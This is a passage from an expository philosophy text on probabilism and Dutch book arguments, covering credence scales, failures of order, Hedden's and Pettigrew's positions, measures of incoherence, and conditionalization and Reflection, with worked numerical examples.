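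Alan Hájek had already objected to this kind of reply. Philosophers standardly define probabilism by the usual probability axioms, and a non-additive function violates them. Elliott accepts the definition but points out that the axioms apply to numerical functions, and that credences, which are probably patterns of connection in the brain, are not functions. Probabilism would then require that some probability function accurately represent a rational agent's credences, and a non-additive function could also represent the same credences in another format.

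However, Elliott does not treat every description that fits the choices as equivalent. In some theories of choice, an agent has an attitude to risk as well as credences and utilities, and this attitude changes how much weight each credence gets. The forecaster might really be 0.6 confident of rain and 0.8 confident of no rain, with a cautious attitude that reduces 0.8 to 0.64 and leaves a weight of 0.36 for rain. She would make the same choices as before, but on the usual reading of such theories, Elliott counts this as a different state of mind, because two separate features of her psychology now determine the weight that credence alone determines in expected utility theory. Elliott also counts as different an agent who makes the same choices but is 0.5 confident of rain and cares less about everything on rainy days. We cannot tell from the forecaster's choices alone which of these agents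 she is.

Some philosophers think that comparisons of confidence are the basic facts, and that numbers only summarise them. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a manuscript on what gives probabilities their meaning, calls their explanations comparativist and lists Bruno de Finetti's work of 1931 among the early sources. Comparisons can sometimes determine exact probabilities. Suppose there are four states, and an agent thinks that the second, third and fourth are equally likely, and that the first is exactly as likely as "the second or the third". The first must then be twice as likely as each of the others, so the only probabilities that fit are 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Orri Stefánsson's *On the Ratio Challenge for Comparativism* (2018) examines how far comparativists can make sense of such ratios.

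With only two states, the comparisons usually narrow down the probabilities much less. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for rain both put rain above no rain, but they can lead to different choices. If an umbrella is worth taking only when the probability of rain is above two thirds, a walker whose probability is 0.6 leaves it at home, and one whose probability is 0.9 takes it. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* argues that in some cases the ratios get their meaning partly from how confidence combines with preference, not just from comparisons of confidence.

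Even if nothing is wrong with the forecaster's credences, her report of them may still be wrong. Someone who knows the length of a plank but reports it as 100 metres, because she is using the multiplicative scale, has given a wrong answer. Weather forecasts also have a public scale, so a listener who hears 0.6 for rain will expect rain on about six such days in ten, and will plan badly if the forecaster means what everyone else calls 0.36.

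### Failures of scale and failures of order

A change of scale could explain some violations of the probability axioms but not others. Some sets of stated probabilities satisfy the axioms once we apply a single increasing function to all of them, meaning one that always turns a larger number into a larger number. For example, squaring the forecaster's 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Such sets have a failure of scale, while sets that no increasing function can repair have a failure of order.

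Suppose she says 0.3 for rain tomorrow and 0.4 for rain and wind. Every state with rain and wind is a state with rain, so rain and wind cannot be more probable than rain. Squaring the numbers gives 0.09 and 0.16, and any other increasing function will also leave the number for rain and wind higher. Saying 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for "not a dry day" is also a failure of order when both phrases refer to the same event, because an increasing function cannot make two different numbers equal.

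We can learn little from a single pair, such as 0.6 for rain and 0.8 for no rain, because the two would add up to 1 on many scales. We can learn more from several pairs. Suppose the forecaster also says 0.6 for a train strike and 0.5 for no strike. If she uses one scale throughout, she is equally confident of rain and a strike, so she should be equally confident of their opposites. But she gave those 0.8 and 0.5. The choice of scale could explain either pair alone, but no single scale can explain both, because her ranking of the events is itself inconsistent.

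The best-known condition on orderings, which Savage's axioms imply, is that adding the same event to both sides of a comparison must not reverse it, provided that the added event cannot occur together with either of the others. A probability can fit an ordering only if the ordering meets this condition, because by additivity both sides gain the same amount. Meacham and Weisberg note that one could reduce Christensen's argument to a defence of this condition and two simpler ones. They see little point in doing so, since the conditions are more plausible than the assumptions about preference that would support them.

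But the condition is not sufficient, as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed. A counterexample takes at least five states. Suppose exactly one of five horses will win a race, and a bettor starts by giving horses 1 to 5 the weights 5, 10, 7, 12 and 14. Comparing events by their total weight gives an ordering that satisfies the condition. If we compare only events that have no horse in common, there are exactly four ties, and the bettor decides to break them:

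| More likely winner | Less likely winner | Weight on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 3 | 12 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 17 |
| 1 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 19 |
| 1, 3 or 4 | 2 or 5 | 24 |

She keeps all her earlier strict comparisons. When two events share a horse, she ignores it and compares what is left, so adding the same horse to both sides never reverses a comparison. Yet no probabilities fit her comparisons. If any did, the probabilities of the four events on the left would add up to more than those of the four on the right. But horses 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice in each column, and horses 2 and 5 each appear once, so the two totals must be equal.

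Checking the bettor's comparisons one pair at a time would reveal nothing wrong. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* describes a stronger test, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti found in 1976. It compares collections of events in which the same state may appear more than once. Some probability fits an agent's ordering if we can extend the ordering to all such collections so that adding the same thing to both sides never changes a comparison and a few simpler conditions hold. The bettor's ordering fails because the left and right columns of the table form the same collection, and she would have to rank it above itself.

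Failures of order can also lead directly to bad choices. Suppose the forecaster who said 0.3 for rain and 0.4 for rain with wind can win a dollar on either event, and she picks the one with the higher number. Her bet is dominated, because the bet on rain pays whenever hers does and also pays if it rains without wind. Rescaling her numbers would not have helped, because it would have kept them in the same order. The forecaster who says 0.6 and 0.8 avoids this kind of mistake as long as she squares her numbers before using them.

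## When stated probabilities that do not add up lead to a sure loss

Suppose the forecaster who says 0.6 for rain and 0.8 for no rain treats each number as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. If she buys both bets, she pays 1.4 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.4 whether or not it rains. If her numbers had been 0.6 and 0.2, a bookmaker could have bought both bets from her for 0.8, and she would have owed him 1, losing 0.2.

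### The theorem and its converse

According to the Dutch book theorem, an agent that buys and sells one-unit bets at its stated probabilities can be made to take a sure loss if those numbers violate a probability axiom. The proof gives a set of losing bets for each axiom. If the forecaster assigns snow a probability of −0.1, she will sell a bet on snow for −0.1, so she pays the buyer 0.1 and owes another 1 if it snows. If she assigns a certain event 0.9, she will sell a bet on it for 0.9 and have to pay out 1. If she assigns it 1.1, she will pay 1.1 for a bet that returns 1.

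For additivity, suppose her numbers for two exclusive events, A and B, add up to more than her number for "A or B". The bookmaker sells her the two separate bets and buys the combined bet from her. She must pay out on the combined bet whatever she wins on the separate ones, so she loses the difference in price. If the two numbers add up to less than her number for "A or B", he reverses the trades.

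In 1955, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman published the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss for an agent whose prices obey the probability axioms. If the prices are probabilities, each bet has an expected value of zero under them. Expected values add, so any finite set of these bets also has an expected value of zero, whereas a set that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value. The argument against incoherent numbers depends on this result, because a sure loss would not count against them if coherent numbers led to one too.

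### The premise about prices

The theorem is about prices, so an argument about credences needs a premise that connects the two. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls this premise Ramsey's Thesis. Suppose a bet pays *S* if X is true and nothing otherwise. Under this thesis, a rational agent with credence *c*(X) in X must pay any price below *c*(X) × *S* for the bet and refuse any price above it. At exactly that price, the agent may do either. If *S* is negative, the agent is selling a bet rather than buying one.

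Pettigrew grants that the agent is neutral about risk and values every pound equally. The argument then needs one more premise, that credences are irrational if they require a series of choices that is certain to leave the agent worse off than some other available series would.

For a coherent agent, Ramsey's Thesis agrees with expected utility. A one-unit bet on rain at price *q* gains 1 − *q* if it rains and loses *q* if it doesn't. If the agent's probability is *p* for rain and 1 − *p* for no rain, the bet's expected value is *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*, so the fair price is *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same formula in its account of Dutch books, weighting the loss by one minus the price. But the forecaster assigns 0.8 to no rain, not 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the formula doesn't use the 0.8.

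### An agent that uses both numbers

The philosopher Brian Hedden raised this objection in 2013. He held that an agent should judge every action, bets included, by adding up the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it, whether or not the credences are coherent. The fair price *q* for a one-unit bet on A then satisfies

*c*(A)(1 − *q*) − *c*(not A)*q* = 0,

so *q* = *c*(A)/(*c*(A) + *c*(not A)). The forecaster's price for the bet on rain is 0.6/1.4 = 3/7, and her price for the bet on no rain is 0.8/1.4 = 4/7. She pays 1 for the pair and receives 1.

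The two rules can require opposite choices. Pettigrew imagines Cináed, who is 60% confident of rain and 20% confident of no rain. Someone offers him £65 for a bet on which he must pay out £100 if it rains. Ramsey's Thesis requires him to sell, since £65 is more than £60. By Hedden's rule, selling is worth 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8, so he should refuse.

Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, work out which incoherent agents this rule protects. They define a fair bet as one that the agent expects to favour neither side, and assume that the agent's numbers for an event and its opposite never sum to zero. They prove that the agent's prices obey the probability axioms, and so permit no Dutch book, exactly when its numbers meet these conditions:

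- The impossible event gets 0.
- The numbers for an event and its opposite never have opposite signs.
- For exclusive events, the numbers add up after the agent divides each by the sum of the numbers for that event and its opposite.

If rain and no rain are the only states, the forecaster meets all the conditions as long as she assigns 0 to the impossible event. The number she assigns to the certain event hardly matters. If it is 2, she divides 2 by 2 + 0 and gets a price of 1, the same price a coherent agent would set.

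Some very odd agents also count as safe from a sure loss under the theorem. In one of Wroński and Godziszewski's examples, the agent assigns −3 to the certain event and −1/3, 2/3 and −1 to three exclusive states, yet its prices for the states are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. They acknowledge that such an agent might be exploitable in other ways. For example, an agent that accepts anything with a positive weighted sum would accept the certain loss of one unit, because −3 × −1 = 3. Their test misses this because it considers only bets at prices the agent regards as fair to both sides.

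### Pettigrew's two replies

Pettigrew first suggests that an incoherent agent may follow either rule. Cináed may either sell his bet or refuse to, and the forecaster may pay either 0.6 and 0.8 or 3/7 and 4/7. Pettigrew then strengthens the other premise, so that credences are irrational if they merely permit a series of choices that is certain to leave the agent worse off than another series would.

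He supports this with a case in which Hedden's rule looks wrong. Dima and Esther both give no rain a credence of 0, but Dima gives rain 0.01 and Esther gives it 0.99. Because neither puts any weight on losing, Hedden's rule says each should pay up to £100 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains. But surely Dima may refuse to pay £99 for a bet she thinks has a 1% chance of winning. Pettigrew admits that other cases favour Hedden. Suppose someone is 0.99 confident of both a proposition and its negation. Under Ramsey's Thesis, she should pay £98 for a bet that pays £100 if the proposition is true. Hedden's rule sets the limit at £50, which seems more sensible.

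This reply may show that something is wrong with the forecaster's credences, but it has little bearing on whether her policy is consistent. If she always pays 3/7 and 4/7, she never makes the permitted bets that would cost her money.

Pettigrew's other reply is to accept Hedden's rule and look for bad choices other than Dutch books. Suppose the forecaster assigns probability 0.6 to rain, 0.8 to no rain and 1 to the certain event. She can have either 10 units for certain or a gamble that pays 8 if it rains and 9 if it doesn't. The certain payment scores 1 × 10 = 10, and the gamble scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 9 = 12. She therefore takes the gamble, although it pays less than 10 whether or not it rains.

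Hedden had given an example of an incoherent agent that no bookmaker could exploit. There are three states, and the agent gives 0.7 to the first, 0.8 to "the first or the second", and 0 to the opposite of each. Pettigrew offers this agent two options:

| Option | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

A is better than B in every state, but the agent picks B because B scores 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2, while A scores 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6.

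Pettigrew proves that Hedden's rule always ranks a dominating option above the option it dominates if and only if the agent's numbers are a probability function multiplied by some constant *M*, greater than 0 and at most 1. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves choices unchanged, as with the weights in Wald's theorem, so Hedden's rule alone cannot rule out an agent with *M* = 0.9. To rule it out, Pettigrew returns to the case of Dima, which suggests that Ramsey's Thesis is right at least for bets on a proposition whose negation gets 0. If so, an agent that gives the certain event 0.9 and the impossible event 0 must accept £91 for a bet on which it is certain to pay out £100. A defender of Hedden's rule who does not share the intuition about Dima can reject this argument.

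The proof about dominance also depends on how the agent scores its options. The forecaster used her number for the certain event to score the payment of 10, and her numbers for rain and no rain to score the gamble. If she had used her numbers for rain and no rain to score both, the certain payment would have scored 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 and she would have taken it. In a blog post, Pruss (2014) proposed a similar rule for comparing several bets. The agent divides the possibilities just finely enough that each bet has a fixed payoff in each part, then scores all the bets with the same numbers. He noted that the rule protects some, but not all, inconsistent agents from Dutch books.

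### A book with three states

Now suppose the forecaster distinguishes a downpour, drizzle and a dry day. She gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and also gives 0.5 to rain, meaning "a downpour or drizzle". She gives 0.7 to "no downpour" and 0.7 to "no drizzle", so every event and its opposite add up to 1. Hedden's rule then makes each price equal to the stated number. A bookmaker proposes three trades, each of which she regards as fair:

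| Trade | Paid or received now | Downpour | Drizzle | Dry day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet on a downpour | −0.3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the bet on drizzle | −0.3 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Sell the bet on rain | +0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She loses 0.1 for certain. Hedden's objection does not help her, because it removes only losses that arise when the numbers for an event and its opposite do not add up to 1. Hers do add up to 1, but they fail additivity elsewhere. In the terms of Wroński and Godziszewski's theorem, her prices for a downpour and drizzle add up to 0.6, while her price for rain is 0.5.

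A Dutch book can also exist when the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite do not add up to 1. In another of Wroński and Godziszewski's examples, an agent gives one third to each of three states and one half to each pair of them. A commenter on a post by Pruss (2020) built a Dutch book from these numbers. The agent is offered a wager that wins 1.8 if the first state occurs and loses 1 otherwise, which it values at 1.8/3 − 1/2 = 0.1. It values the same wager on each of the other two states equally, so it accepts all three. One wager wins and two lose, for a total of 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. Pruss agreed with the calculation. He had been surprised to find that some inconsistent numbers permit no Dutch book, even though scoring with them always leads to a dominated choice somewhere.

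### Numbers that no decision uses

The forecaster can avoid the loss in the table by scoring every act with only her numbers for the three finest states. Her numbers for a downpour, drizzle and a dry day total 1.1, so her fair prices are 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11, which add up to 1. Her price for the bet on rain is 6/11, so she buys the two separate bets for a total of 6/11, sells the combined bet for the same amount, and loses nothing.

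The 0.5 that she stated for rain does not affect her choices under this policy. She would choose the same way if she had said 0.2 or 0.9. She says that rain and a dry day are equally likely, but if someone offers her the same prize on either, she picks rain. She chooses as an expected utility maximiser with a probability of 6/11 for rain would, but her stated numbers still break the axioms.

Wroński and Godziszewski reject this escape. A bet on rain has two outcomes, winning and losing, so they think the agent should price it using its credences in rain and in no rain, and ignore its credences in the different kinds of rain. They grant that this is debatable. Their objection is about how an agent ought to work out a price, and it does not identify a bad choice. The agent puts nonnegative weights on a fixed list of states and its choices maximise a weighted sum, so nobody can make a Dutch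 book against them.

The list of states must stay fixed, because describing a state in more detail can change the total weight on it, as it did for the forecaster who used 0.6 and 0.8 without squaring them. The unused number can also mislead other people. A colleague who hears her say 0.5 and offers to sell her the bet on rain for 0.52 will expect her to refuse, but she will accept.

Pruss explored a way to avoid some bad choices while still using the numbers for combined events. His agent counts an act's lowest payoff in full, provided that the certain event gets 1, and then adds each increase to a higher payoff multiplied by the agent's number for getting at least that much. The gamble that pays 8 or 9 is then worth 8 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the forecaster prefers the certain 10. Pruss (2019) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent has a credence of only 0.01 in each of two cases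 that together cover every possibility. An act that pays 99 in one case and 101 in the other is worth 2 by the ordinary sum and 99.02 by his method. He describes the method as harm reduction for people whose numbers are inconsistent but who never give an event a lower number than one of its parts, and admits that many irrational agents fail even this condition.

Even with this method, the forecaster considers each trade in the table fair on its own. She sees that together they lose her 0.1 only if she adds them up before accepting them. In a later post, Pruss (2020) wrote that an agent that knows which choices are coming can pick the best sequence and stick to it, but an agent that does not know may end up with a dominated sequence. He thought he could sketch a proof that this problem arises whenever additivity fails.

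### Bets valued together

Any Dutch book with several bets depends on the agent judging each bet separately. The forecaster might object that she never does this. Once she has bought the bet on a downpour for 0.3, adding the bet on drizzle would give her a bet on rain, for which she would pay only 0.5 in total. She therefore offers only 0.2 for the bet on drizzle, and the bookmaker's plan fails.

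In the blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz tries to avoid this objection by imagining a second agent with the same credences as the forecaster. This agent cares only about the money from the transaction it is currently considering. It maximises expected utility and still makes a sure loss. Schwarz concludes that its credences are at fault, because it chooses soundly and its desires, though strange, are not irrational. On his argument, the forecaster's credences are then at fault too, since whether they are reasonable should not depend on what she wants.

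Schwarz says he isn't entirely happy with the claim that the second agent's losses are irrational, since by stipulation it doesn't care about its total wealth. He also has to exclude propositions that a bet would affect. For example, an agent may be confident that it will buy no bets today, but it would be foolish to pay much for a bet on this, because buying the bet makes the proposition false. So he assumes that if the axioms hold for credences that bets don't affect, they hold for all credences.

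His argument works against the three-state forecaster but not against her colleague, who says 0.6 and 0.8 and knows of only two states. An agent with those credences that maximises expected utility in Hedden's sense pays 3/7 and 4/7 for bets that return 1 on each state, even if it values each bet without considering the others. These prices add up to 1, so buying both bets does not guarantee a loss.

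### The argument without a bookmaker

Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), argues that the sure loss is only a symptom of a defect in the beliefs, which matters even though few people ever meet a bookmaker who knows their credences. On his account, a credence of two thirds *sanctions* a bet at two to one as fair, other things being equal, even if the person has good reasons not to bet, such as a dislike of risk. If reasoning alone shows that a set of odds guarantees a loss, something is wrong with the odds, and therefore with any one person's beliefs that sanction all of them.

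This version also applies to a being with no preferences, whose beliefs can be defective even if it never acts on them. Christensen does not claim to have a conclusive proof. Mahtani develops the comparison with logic further in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. She counts an agent as incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, much as a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true.

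Without the bookmaker, the argument still needs the premise about prices. Christensen has to say which odds a credence sanctions, and a follower of Hedden will say that a credence of 0.6 in rain sanctions a price of 0.6 only if the credence in no rain is 0.4. Christensen anticipates a related worry, that the link between credences and odds comes from expected utility theory, which already assumes coherence. He replies that the link is plausible even to people who know nothing about the laws of probability. That may be true in the ordinary case, but it is less clear that people have a firm intuition about what price a credence of 0.6 in rain sanctions when the credence in no rain is 0.8.

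### How incoherent an agent is

Whether someone is open to a Dutch book is a yes-or-no question that doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones. Wroński and Godziszewski mention an agent that gives two exclusive states 0.2 each and gives 0.399 to "one or the other". A bookmaker could win only 0.001 from this agent with one-unit bets. To make that distinction, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed ways to measure incoherence by the size of the sure loss. One measure divides the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by the total of the stakes. The forecaster who treats 0.6 and 0.8 as prices loses 0.4 on two one-unit bets and scores 0.2. The three-state forecaster loses 0.1 on three one-unit bets and scores about 0.03.

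Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) uses such measures to explain why people who will never be fully coherent should still try to be less incoherent. She argues that they can always move their credences towards coherence in a way that reduces the possible sure loss and is certain to make them more accurate. De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend the idea to learning, and recommend that incoherent agents avoid plans for changing their credences that would increase the possible sure loss.

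Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts the general strategy but denies that a smaller sure loss means better decisions. His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. If he sells a one-unit bet on each for 0.2, he receives 0.4 and owes 1, so he scores 0.6/2 = 0.3 on the measure above. Raising both numbers to 0.5 brings the score down to 0. But suppose he must choose between these options:

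| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility at the known chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua decides using his number for heads, he picks G as long as that number is below one third, and G is the better choice given what he knows about the coin. Once he raises the number to 0.5, he picks F. Konek adds that although credences of 0.2 and 0.794 permit a small Dutch book and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 do not, the first pair would serve Joshua at least as well in every choice between two options that depend on the coin.

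Konek proposes instead to measure how far an agent's choices fall short of the best available, averaged over the decisions it might face. With suitable weights on those decisions, this average is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an agent expects to score best by using its actual credence. He then applies the known result that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones score better in every state.

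This result also depends on how the agent uses its numbers. In Konek's example, Joshua decides with one number at a time. When he uses his 0.2 for heads, he gives tails a weight of 0.8, whatever probability he states for tails. An agent that follows Hedden's rule would use both stated numbers, so with 0.2 for each it would give heads and tails equal weight and pick F. It would still pick F after raising both numbers to 0.5.

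## Decisions taken in sequence and the law of total probability

A Dutch book can also consist of bets made at different times. Suppose a forecaster this morning gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5. She thinks her barometer is as likely to fall by evening as not. If the barometer falls, she will give rain a probability of 0.9, and if it doesn't, 0.3.

By the law of total probability, the probability of rain equals the average of its probabilities in each case, weighted by the probability of the case. With θ for rain and z for a falling barometer,

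P(θ) = P(z) × P(θ given z) + P(not z) × P(θ given not z).

The forecaster's evening numbers average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, but this morning she says 0.5.

Examining her decisions one at a time would not reveal this fault. Her morning choices maximise expected utility under a probability of 0.5, and her evening choices do so under 0.9 or 0.3. With the utilities from the umbrella table, she takes the umbrella if the barometer falls and leaves it otherwise. A colleague whose evening probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, which do average 0.5, would do the same.

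### Conditional probabilities and later credences

The axioms allow the discrepancy because her conditional probability of rain this morning and her credence in rain this evening are different things. The first is the price she would set this morning for a bet on rain with a refund if the barometer doesn't fall. Suppose her morning choices give these weights to the four joint states:

| | Rain | No rain |
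|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Barometer does not fall | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Her conditional probability of rain is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if the barometer falls and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it doesn't. These average 0.5, her probability of rain, because 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Savage's axioms, applied to her preferences this morning, guarantee this equality but do not constrain what she will prefer this evening. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, accordingly separates the norms for beliefs held at one time from the norms that link earlier beliefs, new information and later beliefs.

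The best-known norm of the second kind is conditionalization, which requires the later credence to equal the earlier conditional probability. The forecaster must violate it for at least one of her two evening credences, because those credences average 0.6, while her conditional probabilities average 0.5 whatever weights she gives the joint states.

### How the bookmaker profits

If the forecaster treats each of her probabilities as a fair price when she trades, a bookmaker who knows them can profit from the discrepancy. This morning he pays her 0.5 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains. This evening he sells it back to her at her new price. He also bets her 0.3, at even odds, that the barometer will not fall.

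| Forecaster's gains and losses | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the bet on rain in the morning | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Buys it back in the evening | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Side bet | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Whether it rains no longer affects how much she wins or loses, because she has sold the bet and bought it back. Without the side bet, she would lose 0.4 in one case and gain 0.2 in the other. Her average loss, weighted by her own probabilities for the barometer, is 0.1, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. A side bet that she considers fair cannot change this average, but the bookmaker can choose one that makes her lose 0.1 in both cases. If her morning number had been higher than the average of her evening numbers, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades.

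The side bet is essential. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, study agents that bet only on the underlying state, here whether it rains. They prove that such an agent is safe from a sure loss exactly when each of its beliefs is a weighted average of the beliefs that may come next. The forecaster's 0.5 meets this condition, because it is one third of 0.9 plus two thirds of 0.3. Her numbers for rain would be consistent if she thought the barometer had a one in three chance of falling.

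The general argument for conditionalization comes from a handout that David Lewis wrote for a course in 1972 and later published as *Why conditionalize?*. Paul Teller presented it in print in 1973. In Lewis's strategy, the bookmaker exploits the difference between the forecaster's conditional probability and her later credence. For example, he buys the refundable bet on rain from her at 0.8. If the barometer falls, he sells it back at 0.9 and she loses 0.1. If it doesn't fall, he gets his money back. A small side bet then spreads the loss, so that she loses 0.05 in either case. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives the general formula, in which her loss is the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the probability of the evidence. She loses another 0.05 from the difference between 0.2 and 0.3, for a total of 0.1.

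Lewis's strategy also works against agents that satisfy the law of total probability. If the forecaster's evening credences were 0.7 and 0.3, they would average 0.5, as the law requires. But the bookmaker could sell her the refundable bet at 0.8 and buy it back at 0.7 if the barometer fell. To find this fault, an examiner needs her morning conditional probabilities as well as her evening credences.

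Gallow emphasises in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that conditionalization protects an agent only if the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Suppose the forecaster considers a downpour, drizzle and a dry day equally likely, and a friend will tell her either "it won't be dry" or "there won't be a downpour". If she conditionalizes on the content of the message, her probability for drizzle rises from one third to one half whichever message she gets. A bookmaker can therefore buy a bet on drizzle from her at one third and sell it back at one half. Her mistake is to ignore how her friend chooses what to say. Both messages are true if it is going to drizzle. If he is equally likely to send either in that case, conditionalizing on his having sent the message she received leaves her probability for drizzle at one third.

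### Beliefs about one's own future beliefs

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen defended a broader principle, Reflection, which covers any foreseen change of credence, whether or not it comes from evidence. Reflection requires a rational agent to give rain a probability of *r* now, on the supposition that she will later give it a credence of *r*. If she does this for every credence she might come to have, her present credence equals the average of those credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The forecaster violates Reflection, and van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker can construct a series of trades like the one above against anyone who violates it.

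Reflection has convincing counterexamples, however. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, imagines someone who is sure that she cannot drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that she will then think she can. If she knows she will have ten drinks tonight, Reflection requires her to be certain now that she will be able to drive safely. He also considers a drug that makes people certain of the result of a coin toss without giving them any information about it. Suppose a correct bet on the toss wins a dollar and a wrong one loses two. Someone who satisfied Reflection would expect to win after taking the drug, and so would have a reason to take it.

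Philosophers disagree about what these cases imply for Lewis's argument for conditionalization, which uses the same kind of trades. Briggs keeps Lewis's argument but rejects the one for Reflection. Someone who violates conditionalization loses on the bets against her in every possible world, while someone who violates Reflection need not lose in worlds where her beliefs are different. Briggs therefore thinks that a violation of Reflection may show only that the agent doubts her future self. Mahtani replies in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that Briggs's test wrongly counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Van Fraassen (1995) still defended a generalised form of Reflection but no longer relied on Dutch books.

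### Refusing the first trade

Maher thinks the argument for Reflection fails because a rational agent looks ahead. If the forecaster knows that she will buy the bet back this evening, she can see this morning that selling it and making the side bet will cost her 0.1. She therefore refuses both and loses nothing. If she is not sure that the bookmaker will return, she might accept the first trades at a favourable price and lose later. Maher denies that taking this risk is irrational, and compares it to walking past the house of a neighbour who could shoot you.

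Skyrms replies that Maher assumes the bookmaker leaves when the forecaster refuses to trade. The bookmaker could instead come back this evening and sell her the bet anyway. By her own morning probabilities, she would then pay 0.6 on average for a bet worth 0.5. Refusing to trade this morning therefore has an expected cost of 0.1, the same as the sure loss. If the bookmaker pays her a tiny premium on every trade, she will prefer the sure loss, because she collects three premiums instead of one.

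The bookmaker also has a reason to return. If he shares her morning probabilities and conditionalizes, he will value the bet at 0.8 or 0.2 this evening, and she will pay 0.9 or 0.3. Foresight therefore protects her only if he doesn't come back or she can stop herself from trading with him. The person in Maher's drinking example has the same problem, and should give someone else her car keys before the first drink.

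### Changing one's mind

These strategies also require the bookmaker to know how the forecaster will respond to the barometer. Suppose it falls and she unexpectedly gives rain a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.9. The bookmaker has paid 0.5 for the bet and lost 0.3 on the side bet, so if he sells the bet back for 0.4, he loses 0.4 overall. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that an agent is open to a Dutch book if it follows a rule specified in advance other than conditionalization, but not if it simply chooses new probabilities after learning something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument shows at most that an agent should not commit itself in advance to a rule other than conditionalization. Skyrms likewise says the proof does not show that an agent must have a rule at all.

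An agent that reconsiders its assumptions may therefore have done nothing wrong, even if its credences before and after do not fit together. But a policy includes what the agent would choose after each possible observation, whether or not it has thought about this beforehand. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, distinguishes norms for how an agent actually updates, how it plans to update and how it is disposed to update. The norm for dispositions applies to a forecaster who would say 0.9 after seeing the barometer fall, even if she has never made a plan.

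Some updating rules allow more than one response to the same evidence. In Pettigrew's example, a meteorologist knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. If she learned that it hit Florida and conditionalized, she would be 75% confident that it hit Panama City. Her rule instead allows her to become either 70% or 80% confident. Both responses violate conditionalization, but a bookmaker who can bet with her only on where the hurricane landed cannot guarantee himself a profit, because she may depart from 75% in either direction. He could guarantee one if she were certain to move to 80%.

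### Fixing the whole plan

The forecaster could instead follow Savage's advice to look before you leap and choose a whole plan this morning. She scores each plan with her weights for the four joint states. With the utilities from the umbrella table, taking the umbrella only if the barometer falls scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.5. Always taking it and never taking it score 5 each, and taking it only if the barometer does not fall scores 3.5.

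She never needs a conditional probability to do this. When the barometer falls, she can compare her remaining options using the weights 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing both by 0.5 would give her conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 but not change which option scores higher. She could state that the probability of rain after a falling barometer is 0.9, or 0.3, and still carry out the same plan.

The bookmaker cannot use her statements against her. When he offers her the bet on rain for 0.9, she gives it a score of 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.05 and refuses, although she has just told him that rain has a probability of 0.9. For an agent that uses joint weights throughout, a series of trades amounts to one large bet on the joint states. Skyrms uses this fact to prove that conditionalization is safe. A bettor who trades with a conditionalizing agent over time can get only payoffs he could have got by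 betting with it at the start.

A forecaster who decides step by step with her evening numbers sometimes acts differently from the planner. Suppose that covering the garden furniture costs 1 and prevents damage of 4 if it rains, so it is worthwhile when the probability of rain is above one quarter. If the barometer hasn't fallen, she gives rain 0.3 and covers the furniture. By the morning weights, covering it in that case scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so the planner's choice to leave it uncovered is better. Pettigrew attributes to Savage, I. J. Good and Peter Brown the general result that, by an agent's present probabilities, its later choices have the highest expected value if it makes them by conditionalizing.

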